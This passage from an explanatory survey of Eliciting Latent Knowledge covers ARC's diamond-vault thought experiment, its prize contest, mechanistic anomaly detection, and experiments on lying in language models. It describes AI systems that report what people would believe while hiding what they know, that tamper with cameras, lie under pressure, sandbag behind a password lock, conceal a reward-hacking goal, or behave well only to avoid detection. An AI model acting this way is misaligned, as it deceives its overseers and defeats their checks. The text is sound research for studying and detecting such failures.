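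The breaker now describes a reporter that takes a shortcut. It answers "Yes, the diamond is safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. In a training case where nobody steals the diamond, the predictor might compute enough by moment 3 to show that people will believe the diamond is safe, but need until moment 6 to show that it really is. The shortcut then saves 30 units of the predictor's computation and still gives the correct answer. If each moment takes enough computation, such shortcuts save more than it takes to look for them. They never cause a mistake in training, because people's beliefs about the training cases are correct.

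After training, a more skilful thief tampers with the camera so well that no clue will ever appear in the footage. The thief will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, it is still unclear whether the thief will take the diamond, but it is already clear that people won't believe there was a theft. The shortcut reporter stops reading and answers that the diamond is safe.

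The builder had assumed that a predictor computes what is true before it computes what people will believe. That may usually be right, but the counterexample holds if the order is reversed in even some cases. The builder can also see from it exactly which assumption to replace.

### The forecasts and the prize

In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. In the ELK report, which notes that its authors disagreed, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that worst-case ELK has a solution and a 25% chance that major progress would qualitatively change their picture of the problem within a year.

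The game had given Christiano and colleagues some reason for optimism. At first, they thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favoured the direct translator. By December 2021, several of their penalties seemed to favour it over the simplest version of the human simulator. They no longer knew whether ELK had a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones. They were optimistic that in 2022 they would come much closer either to solving ELK or to understanding what made it so difficult.

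In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes to other people who took the builder's role. ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*, and awarded 32 prizes of 5,000 to 20,000 dollars and 24 honourable mentions of 1,000 dollars each, totalling 274,000 dollars. A proposal didn't have to solve ELK to win a prize, but it had to overcome all the counterexamples that ARC had listed so far.

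Here are four of the prize-winning ideas:

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI guess the predictor's internal state | True answers carry useful information about that state | The reporter hides a code in details that people can't check, such as events on the far side of the Moon |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | If a thief puts up a false screen faster and faster, the human simulator suddenly changes its answer once the screen goes up between two camera frames | The predictor may store facts as sentences, so adding the word "not" is a small change inside it but a large change in the world |
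| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what the answers require | This could discard the information that a reporter needs to predict people's beliefs | The most compact code may itself come from simulating people |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter might need only a small update each time | A stronger predictor may start reasoning in a new way, and simulating people may be simpler than translating the new part |

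Several proposals contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered. ARC said it had underestimated how much they would converge. Its summary groups about 90% of the proposals into fewer than twenty families.

This convergence makes the failures weaker evidence that ELK has no solution. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% chance that a solution exists and thinks that, if it does, each independent approach has a 2% chance of finding it. The chance that a solution exists would fall below 2% after 197 independent failures, but only to about 40% after twenty. The contest was much closer to twenty independent attempts than to 197. However, when so many people think of the same ideas, they are less likely to have all missed a simple one.

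### What ARC did next

The next approach from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was *mechanistic anomaly detection*. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the diamond example and is about how to tell whether a model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or that someone will tamper with the cameras to make it look as if it has. The idea is to find why the model normally predicts footage of a safe diamond, and raise an alarm when it makes the same prediction for a different reason. Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, explained on AXRP in July 2023 that people could then detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

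This requires a precise account of what a "reason" is. ARC hopes to get one from *heuristic arguments*, which are plausible but fall short of proof. A typical step is to treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them. ARC still sees this as work on ELK. Its job advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, says that the ELK report describes ARC's high-level agenda and that heuristic reasoning is ARC's approach to that agenda.

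David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that it is "always a little fuzzy" what counts as a sufficient explanation of a model's behaviour. Some behaviour has no deeper explanation inside the model. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training text. But if researchers also accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to" without further explanation, they could miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

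Rare failures are another obstacle. Suppose one model checks another's outputs for catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) points out that a smarter model could fool this detector, and that even a perfect detector might have to check an enormous number of random inputs to find a catastrophe. If one input in a million leads to a catastrophe, a million random tests have a 37% chance of finding none.

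ARC had already tried to estimate the probability of such rare events in language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that methods using a model's internal workings beat naive sampling, although the method closest to ARC's own ideas did worse than a more targeted kind of sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks and the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a "mechanistic" method should be able to estimate it at least as well.

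The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, describes a mechanistic method as one that never assumes unseen cases resemble observed ones. In an example from number theory, each whole number up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) gets a value of $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average.

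Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and their values add up to 20. The sampling estimate is $20/1{,}000 = 0.02$, which assumes that the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate could start from the heuristic assumptions that $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common and that knowing one number's value doesn't help to predict another's. The unchecked numbers are then expected to average zero, so the estimate is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. Nobody has proved the second assumption. If it is false, ARC expects that some further argument would correct the estimate.

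The same distinction matters in the vault, where sampling the cases people can check would never expose a human simulator, because it answers all of them correctly. A mechanistic method would have to predict the reporter's behaviour in the cases people can't check from how the reporter works.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can now estimate the average output of certain neural networks with random weights more efficiently than by sampling, using only the weights. These networks are multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest kinds. ARC has announced a contest on its blog, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve its algorithms for them. An entry's error can be measured, so people don't have to argue about whether it works, as they do with an ELK proposal.

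Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that ARC must identify and use in its estimates. The Alignment Research Center account says ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this problem. Its author thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has spent little time on real-world data, but now sees that work as a set of bounded technical questions rather than a problem it doesn't know how to approach. The author thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a system to.

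Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part closest to the original vault problem, is mostly on hold. Nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the author can't say how it would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic.

A counterexample from the 2022 contest has also come up again. Some proposals tried to recognise a human simulator by its internal workings, but the simulator could be so scrambled that inspecting it revealed nothing useful. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled this way, so ARC plans to watch the model's structure form during training instead of analysing only the finished model.

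The programme still targets the worst case, according to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

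### How the record should change an estimate

ELK in the worst case is still unsolved almost five years after the report, but the original forecasts are hard to score. The 50% was the chance that a solution exists, and failing to find one can't refute that. The 25% was the chance of major progress within a year. ARC did change its approach, but it found neither a solution nor a general argument that there isn't one, and the forecast included no definition of major progress. Even if there was no major progress, an event with a 25% chance won't happen about three times out of four. The recent 10% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures because it concerns one programme and includes a deadline.

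The way attempts fail is more informative. A researcher should raise the estimate if the breaker has to make increasingly strong assumptions. The breaker only had to assume a large predictor to defeat the complexity penalty. To defeat the proposal to compress the predictor's state, the breaker also had to assume a way to approximate the best possible code with little computation, and ARC wasn't sure that one existed. It is also encouraging when a failure identifies a specific assumption to replace, or when a vague question becomes one with a measurable answer, as with random networks.

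The estimate should fall if the same counterexample keeps defeating methods that look different. Many of the prize proposals failed in cases where simulating a person was simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. The estimate should also fall if a repair brings back the original problem, as imitative generalisation did when it left people with an accurate model they couldn't interpret. Finding a clear case that no method can handle would lower the chance that a solution exists, but it would still be useful. Researchers could stop looking for a fully general method and ask which assumptions would rule that case out.

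It is easy to overestimate how much progress on one problem helps with a neighbouring one. The results on random networks are good evidence that estimating their behaviour is tractable, but much weaker evidence that ELK is, because a random network hasn't learned anything that it could report or conceal. The most useful result to watch for is a full explanation of even one small trained network that improves ARC's estimates of that network's behaviour. It would be the first evidence that the method can handle learned structure and would justify a higher estimate for the programme. If researchers keep failing on small examples, they have little reason to expect success on a predictor large enough to run the vault.

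## Weighing the arguments on truthful reporting in practice

Nobody has found a worst-case solution to ELK, but developers may only need a method that works on the models they actually train. ARC's counterexamples are only weak evidence that no such method exists. The practical dispute is mostly about what training usually produces and whether that would change as systems become more capable.

### The model has already worked out the answer

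The simplest argument for optimism starts from how a reporter works:

1. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to work out what happens in the vault.
2. A reporter that shares this computation can translate the result with little extra work, while a human simulator also has to model a person's reasoning.
3. Training tends to find the reporter that needs the least extra work.

So a reporter trained on questions that people can answer will probably be honest about other questions too.

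The argument's weak point is its claim that simulating a person takes more work than translating what the predictor knows. A language model trained on human writing has already learned to predict what people would say about almost anything, so its reporter could easily give either the predictor's answer or the answer a person would give. Translation also gets harder as the predictor's concepts become less like ours.

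Labelling mistakes are a further problem. If they follow a pattern, training on the labels will tend to produce a human simulator, because it fits the mistaken labels better than a truthful reporter would.

The pattern of labelling errors matters a great deal. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer presses the wrong button at random in 5% of cases. The correct answer is still the best guess about the label, so both reporters score 95%. Now suppose the engineer nearly always overlooks one kind of timing bug. When that bug appears, the human simulator answers "correct" and gets the reward, while the direct translator answers "incorrect" and loses it. Errors give the human simulator this advantage only if the reporter can recognise a type of case where the label is more likely to be wrong than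 right.

The amount of data also matters. Suppose labellers make patterned mistakes in 20 of 10,000 cases. Specifying which 20 takes about 205 bits. If training chose the shortest description that fits the labels, it would select a direct translator with a list of exceptions over any human simulator whose description is more than 205 bits longer than the translator's alone. With 10 million cases and the same error rate, the list takes about 208,000 bits, while the human simulator's description stays the same length. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation suggests that collecting more labels could make a human simulator more likely unless the labels also become more accurate.

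The practical reply is to clean the labels and leave out doubtful cases. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests using labels of mixed quality instead. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight was in each case, so that it can learn how answers change as oversight improves. Once they deploy it, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. No training label comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might give the true answer, or the answer an extremely careful person would give after seeing only the footage.

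### The formal result from 2026

Friedl and colleagues turn the argument about labels into theorems. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. In the code example, the diagram has four main variables:

- $Y$ is whether the code is really correct.
- $D$ is the AI's answer.
- $E$ is the evaluator's best guess about $Y$.
- $U$ is the reward, which is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise.

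The AI also has its own causal model of the world, which may be wrong. The AI's answer is honest if it gives the most probable value of $Y$ under this model, given what the AI observes.

Under this definition, the wording of a question can change the honest answer. Suppose a predictor gives a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, 35% that it is in the robber's pack and 25% that it is out of the country. An honest reporter answers "in the vault" when asked where the diamond is. But it answers "No" when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, because there is a 60% chance that it isn't.

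Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* over a range of conditions if it always acts in the way that maximises its expected reward. They prove three main results:

1. If the AI's observations are enough to identify the truth and the AI is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.
2. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an *evaluation simulator*, which answers with whatever the evaluator would believe.
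3. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof of the third result relies on the same ambiguity as the two reporters in the vault. While the evaluator $E$ matches the truth, an agent that only tries to match $E$ performs perfectly. If the strategy could produce any agent that performs perfectly, it could produce this one, which gives a false answer when $E$ is wrong.

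The theorem's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of getting an honest reporter, but it doesn't give the probability of getting one. It would still hold if training produced an honest reporter 99 times out of 100. It would no longer apply if developers had good evidence that their method favours direct translators, perhaps because the method examines the model's internal workings.

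The other assumptions mostly make the problem easier than the real one. The AI and its developers use the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch. The AI is never wrong about what it observes, and every question clearly refers to one variable. The first two results also assume that the AI's answer affects only its reward. That assumption fails in the SmartVault once the reporter's answers influence which plan the system carries out.

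### Shared concepts and drifting concepts

Ontology mismatch would matter less if people and AI systems naturally used similar concepts. John Wentworth's idea of *natural abstractions* gives a reason to expect this:

1. The structure of the world makes some concepts useful to anyone who predicts it well.
2. People and capable AI systems predict the same world.

So a capable predictor will probably have something close to our concept of a diamond, and a reporter can translate it.

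*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) used similar reasoning when it proposed a way to carry an agent's goals over to a new model of the world. The old and new models describe the same reality, so one can expect them to resemble each other. But as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued, two models can make the same predictions about everything observable and still have very different internal structures.

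*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a translation must exist anyway. In the simplest case, take two separate sources of evidence, such as the camera footage $X_1$ and the readings $X_2$ from a scale under the pedestal. Suppose a person can tell from either source alone whether the diamond is there. Suppose also that the predictor's internal variables $M$ explain everything the two sources have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $M$. The person's conclusion is then a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$:

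$$f(X_1) = g(X_2)$$

Once $M$ is fixed, the two sides are independent but always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. So $M$ determines whether the diamond is there, and some function translates the predictor's variables into the person's concept.

However, this result is weakest when a thief has tampered with the vault's camera, which is when people need it most. Nobody can then tell from the footage alone whether the diamond is there, so the conditions fail. *Natural Latents* shows that the result still holds with small errors in the conditions, but if tampering is rare, the average error can be small even when every tampering case goes wrong. Even if a translation exists, training may never find it, because the human simulator gets the same reward.

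*Natural Latents* argues that people, and people and AI systems, already share many concepts, partly because human language works at all. Pessimists worry about what happens next:

1. As a predictor improves, it may replace its concepts with more useful ones.
2. A reporter that translated the old concepts may mistranslate the new ones.

So an honest reporter may become misleading without anyone changing it.

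The best reply is to keep training the reporter along with the predictor. Each update then only has to preserve an existing translation, which should be easier than finding one from scratch. But the updates must be very reliable. If each of 1,000 updates preserves the translation with probability 99.9%, and nobody corrects the mistakes, it has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. At 99.999% per update, the chance is 99%. Retraining on easy questions can correct errors that affect those questions, but not errors that appear only in cases people can't check.

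### Making do with weaker systems

Some optimists think people can avoid the problem for a while:

1. AI systems whose work people can check may be useful enough to get the world through the most dangerous period.
2. Developers can wait for better methods before they use systems whose work nobody can check.

So people may not need honest answers about things they can't check until much better methods exist.

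Soares objects to a related proposal by Eric Drexler, which divides AI into many narrow services. He expects the services either to be too limited to matter or to include at least one general enough to raise the whole alignment problem. He also thinks that undivided systems would become dangerous before people and narrow services could make the world safe. Christiano and colleagues worry that systems which choose incomprehensible plans may work very well, which would give someone a strong incentive to deploy one even at significant risk.

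The argument is strongest for tasks with a reliable test, such as a mathematical proof that software can verify, and much weaker for tasks such as judging whether a complicated factory is safe. Even if the argument succeeds, it only gives a reason to think people will need truthful reporting later, and doesn't make it any easier to achieve. The claim that developers will wait also depends on what companies and governments do, and better reporters wouldn't make it true.

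### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, hopes to remove the motive for deception. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI and named three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, goals, and the ability to act in the world. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals of its own and has much less ability to act. The argument that such a system would be honest runs as follows:

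1. AI systems learn to deceive when training rewards them for the effects of their answers, or when they imitate people who deceive.
2. Developers can train a predictor without either influence.

So the predictor would have little reason to deceive anyone.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training would work. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Developers first sort the training data into established facts, such as direct measurements, and records of what somebody said. If a guard wrote that the diamond is safe, the data record only that the guard wrote it. During training, the predictor must evaluate "the diamond is safe" as one possible explanation for what the guard wrote, so it has to assign a probability to the claim itself. It might also evaluate the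 explanation that a thief had fooled the guard.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict the result of his own team's World Cup match. He can predict a loss, then lose on purpose. A predictor that learns from a fixed record of the past can't raise its score this way.

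Bengio doesn't claim that this solves ELK. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a predictor that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It might fail to mention things it could have worked out, but with enough data and computation, its confident answers would be right. Operators could then treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. For uncertain events, they could ask whether the probability of harm is within a given range. This would be safe but not necessarily useful, since the predictor might answer "unknown" to most questions about complicated plans.

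Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

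They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In his talk, Bengio compared this to winning at the board game Go by choosing moves at random. If one move in 100 is good enough and the game takes 100 moves, the chance of winning is $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$.

However, this calculation assumes that every good move takes separate luck, while a single misunderstanding can cause many matching errors. If the predictor comes to treat "X is true" as "well-informed people would say X", it would miss every danger that people can't see, without having planned anything. That kind of failure may be far more common than the Go comparison implies, and data that consist mostly of human statements might make it more likely.

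Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn facts instead, because one fact can explain what many different sources say. They present this as an assumption that still needs checking. They specify what sorting facts from statements must achieve but give no method, and they acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved". When asked which part might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the predictor's variables would drift. He suggested comparing how the predictor uses words with how an ordinary language model uses them, but this would help only where the ordinary model is right.

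LawZero says its safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The design removes some familiar reasons to lie, which makes it a promising way to avoid deliberate deception. It is less clear that the design avoids the human simulator, which gives false answers without trying to achieve anything. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio accepted that people want AI agents and are building them. He thinks a predictor could still help in the short term by monitoring those agents.

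### Deception remains useful

An agent's goals may give it reasons to deceive even if its developers trained it not to:

1. Deceiving people helps with many goals, and this is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on how developers train a system.
2. A capable system is good at discovering useful facts and using them.

So as a system becomes more capable, it will probably rediscover deception.

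Soares sees three ways to prevent deception, all of them difficult. Developers could make deception useless to the system, but that would require giving it goals that deception doesn't serve, which is most of the alignment problem. They could keep the system from noticing that deception is useful, but facts are so closely connected that it could work this one out from others. Or they could train it not to act on that knowledge, but it might later find the same advantage in a form the training didn't cover.

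Suppose the vault's developers penalise every plan that covers the camera. A better planner might instead adjust the power supply so that the camera repeats old frames, which would have the same effect without covering it.

The best reply is that this argument applies more to planners than to reporters. A reporter that only translates has no goal that lying would help it achieve. Such a reporter also makes deception less useful to the planner, because tampering with the camera no longer earns a good rating.

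But the search may then find the reporter's mistakes. Suppose the reporter wrongly approves one tampering plan in 10,000. If the search covers a million such plans, about 100 will pass. A reporter that looks almost perfect on randomly chosen plans could therefore fail regularly on the plans a search selects. Developers can test for this failure, which seems a more immediate threat than deliberate deception by the reporter.

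### A sudden gain in capability

Soares thinks a reporter could also fail abruptly:

1. At some point, a system's abilities may suddenly extend far beyond its training, while its alignment doesn't. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".
2. A reporter trained before that point may be unable to interpret the system afterwards.

So the reporter may stop working just when the system becomes dangerous.

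He compares this with studying mammal brains as they evolve. Researchers might learn to decode what an animal sees, and their tools might continue to work on early primates. But once the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, the tools can't interpret their thoughts about topology. The system's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human technology comes from culture rather than genetic changes. In that case, developers might not be able to correct the system through further training. A reporter might keep up if it became more capable along with the system, but developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through the same sudden change.

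Christiano replies that Soares hasn't described any particular way of thinking for which a reporter would fail. He has looked for examples himself. A system might search for ideas internally, reason about how to think better, or invent new algorithms with alignment problems of their own. Patterns of thought that happen to gain influence could also spread within it. He thinks some of these are real problems but doesn't see why any of them should be fatal. In his picture, developers would also update the reporter along with the predictor at every training step, so it wouldn't have to decode a finished mind from the outside.

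Critics answer that stating the problem precisely may itself be the hard part. If so, researchers who work only on failures they can describe may never reach it. This is a fair warning, but without a mechanism it is hard to know what evidence would count against Soares's claim, or which reporter would be less vulnerable. Still, the fact that nobody has described a convincing mechanism is only weak evidence that none exists.

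One possible mechanism is simple enough to study now. A system that writes notes and rereads them can gain abilities without any change to its weights, much as people do through culture. A reporter trained before the system had those notes might misinterpret how the system uses them.

### Whether a language model has anything to report

A more basic objection concerns the idea of honesty itself:

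1. To be honest is to say what one believes.
2. Language models have no beliefs, only tendencies to produce certain text.

So there are no honest answers to elicit.

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Friedl and colleagues contrast theories that treat beliefs as representations inside the mind with theories that define them by how someone behaves. The first kind of theory implies that researchers should look for a part of the model that stores a fact and affects its behaviour, while the second implies that they should check whether the model's answers and choices are consistent with each other.

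*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tries to measure lying separately from inaccuracy, accepts that people still debate whether models have beliefs. It looks for answers that a model gives consistently across related questions, and reports that larger models pass these consistency checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the beliefs researchers elicit from a model predict its decisions. It concludes that describing models in terms of beliefs can be useful, but adds that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models have beliefs.

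ELK doesn't depend on whether the predictor's information counts as a belief. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that a jeweller will test the stone on the pedestal next week and find glass, while the reporter's answer is that the diamond is there. People need the information behind that forecast either way.

A narrower form of the objection is harder to rebut. If a model answers "Yes" to six phrasings of the same question and "No" to four others, it may have no settled answer for a reporter to translate. Even answering "Yes" to all ten would be only weak evidence of honesty, because a good human simulator would be just as consistent.

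### What experiments could settle

Experiments can test several of these premises if researchers know the answers to the hard questions but withhold them from training.

| Premise | Possible experiment | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training usually finds the direct translator | Train many reporters on easy questions, then count how many are honest on hard ones | Whether they are also honest about things no person knows |
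| Patterned labelling mistakes produce human simulators | Add patterned mistakes to some training sets and the same number of random ones to others | Whether the mistakes people really make have the same effect |
| Concepts stay translatable as a predictor improves | Stop updating a reporter while the predictor keeps learning, and compare it with one that developers keep updating | Whether a larger or more sudden gain would break both |
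| A reporter can withstand a search for its mistakes | Let increasingly powerful planners look for harmful plans that the reporter approves | Whether a stronger planner would find more |
| Consequence-invariant training rarely produces coordinated errors | Train many small predictors from different starting points and look for errors that all hide the same harm | Whether much rarer failures exist |

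If the last experiment finds no coordinated errors in 1,000 predictors, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. That would be useful to know, but it would provide almost no support for a safety guarantee as strong as one in a billion, which would still depend on theory.

Tests of sudden gains in ability could also support Soares's argument more strongly than they could weaken it. A reporter that failed after a modest gain would give the argument the concrete example it lacks, while one that kept working would show only that it could handle a gain of that size.

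Experiments on reporters cannot test other premises, such as whether companies would wait for better methods or whether a model that passes every behavioural test believes what it reports.

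## Reading the experiments on truthful reporting

Many experiments have tested whether language models report what they know. Nearly all use facts that people can check, so how much each experiment shows about questions people can't check depends on its design.

### What a good test needs

A good test of truthful reporting meets three conditions:

1. The model demonstrably knows the answer. Otherwise a false answer may just be a mistake.
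2. Something pushes the model towards a different answer. Otherwise an honest answer is easy to get and shows little.
3. Researchers use labels only from cases that people could check. Otherwise the labels give away the answer that the method is supposed to extract.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that comes close to this. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow secret instructions and deny knowing about them. A simple cipher hides the instructions by replacing each letter with the one 19 places later in the alphabet, so "treat each moment like high drama" becomes "mkxtm xtva fhfxgm ebdx abza wktft". The model also obeys encrypted instructions it never saw in training, so it must be able to read them. Someone who can't break the cipher can't tell whether the model's denials are true, and the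 researchers didn't let the methods they tested use the key.

Even this test differs from the SmartVault in the reason for the false answer. The model denies the instruction because its developers trained it to, whereas a human simulator gives a false answer because people would believe it.

The difference affects the first condition. Most experiments find out what a model knows by asking it the same question without pressure to lie. That works if the pressure causes the false answer. But a human simulator would tell even a neutral questioner that the stolen diamond is safe, and the test would record the answer as an honest mistake. A model could therefore do well in most of these experiments and still be a human simulator.

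### Why clear examples of lies are scarce

To score a lie detector, researchers need some answers that are clearly deceptive and others that are clearly honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks these examples. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways an apparent example can mislead.

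Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit more than a plan. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

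The model may also be playing a role. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts it as a secret service agent who has kept quiet about an incident at a secure facility and now has to answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as in a short story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job whoever wrote such a prompt probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher.

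Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and had great difficulty getting it to say anything else. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its answer was honest.

One way around these problems is to label answers using the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the reasoning includes a plan to deceive, the answer is easy to label as deceptive. But if the model deceives without writing out a plan, this method labels the answer as honest, so a detector that scores well may only recognise deception that the model has put into words.

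In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute describe a related difficulty. To prove that a model holds a hidden belief, researchers must already have some way to detect the lie. Tests can therefore contain only lies that researchers can detect in at least one setting.

These objections are strongest against detectors of deliberate deception. A reporter can fail ELK without intending anything, so an ELK test doesn't have to determine whether the model was scheming or playing a part. It still has to show that the model knew the answer, which is hard because of the problems with reflexes and changed beliefs.

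### Early work

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth signal inside language models without using any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). The probe gives the two statements probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ of being true, and training minimises

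$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. On average, the method was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many features other than truth satisfy the same conditions. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the prompts, the probe often found the opinion instead of the answer. The probe could equally well find the feature "a person would believe this", because someone who accepts one answer usually rejects the other.

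Alex Mallen and colleagues used labels, but tested their probes on questions harder than the labelled ones. They trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. On the harder questions, their best type of probe recovered 75% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts. The experiment meets the third condition well, but the models' mistakes could be an automatic response to the name.

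In their 2023 work on weak-to-strong generalisation, OpenAI researchers tested whether a strong model copies the mistakes of a weak teacher. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. With an extra training term that let GPT-4 keep confident answers that conflicted with the labels, it typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was much better than its teacher but below GPT-4's full ability. The result is mildly encouraging for training on labels with systematic mistakes. However, GPT-4 had probably already learned about such tasks from human text, and it couldn't have learned facts that no person knows that way.

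### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* tests whether models lie under pressure. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples is built around a claim, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". The researchers first put the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for an employer. Then they ask about the claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two indirect questions.

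The researchers count a lie if the neutral answers agree with each other but contradict the answer the model gave under pressure. They record that the model has no clear belief if the neutral answers disagree with each other.

The researchers tested 30 models in early 2025. Among ten of them, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across a set of 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum) but less honest (−0.60).

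The honesty score is one minus the lying rate, so an evasive answer counts the same as an honest one, and a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying in 73% of cases, but none of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46%. Small differences between models mean little, because an automated judge labels the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 86% of the 150 examples they labelled by hand.

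Two simple remedies helped somewhat. An instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 percentage points. Fine-tuning that moved the models' activations towards those of an honest answer raised the scores by 7 and 13 points.

The researchers also told GPT-4o to drop its role and asked whether its earlier answer had been true. Its self-reports matched the researchers' labels in 84% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. This is some evidence that the benchmark detects contradictions the model can recognise.

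The MASK benchmark shows that a model can know a fact and still not report it. It gives little direct evidence about questions people can't check, because a model that reports what a human would believe, instead of what it knows, could pass. The results are also old. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* says that only a few newer frontier models have reported MASK results, so it is unclear whether larger models are still less honest.

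### Making dishonest models more honest

Wang and colleagues compared many methods on five kinds of dishonesty. They trained only on data unrelated to the settings they tested.

| Setting | What the model knows | Why it misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | The answer to a multiple-choice question | The prompt implies that the user will misuse the answer |
| Password lock | How to solve a maths problem | Developers trained it to imitate a weaker model unless a password appears |
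| Secret constraint | What an encrypted instruction says | Developers trained it to deny knowing |
| Auditing game | Its goal of exploiting flaws in the models that score its answers | Developers trained it to hide the goal |
| MASK | A fact from the prompt or from general knowledge | Its assigned role makes a lie useful |

The best training method used examples of confessions. In one, a car-repair assistant instructed to play down dangerous faults tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal. When the driver asks whether this was honest, the assistant admits it was minimising a serious problem.

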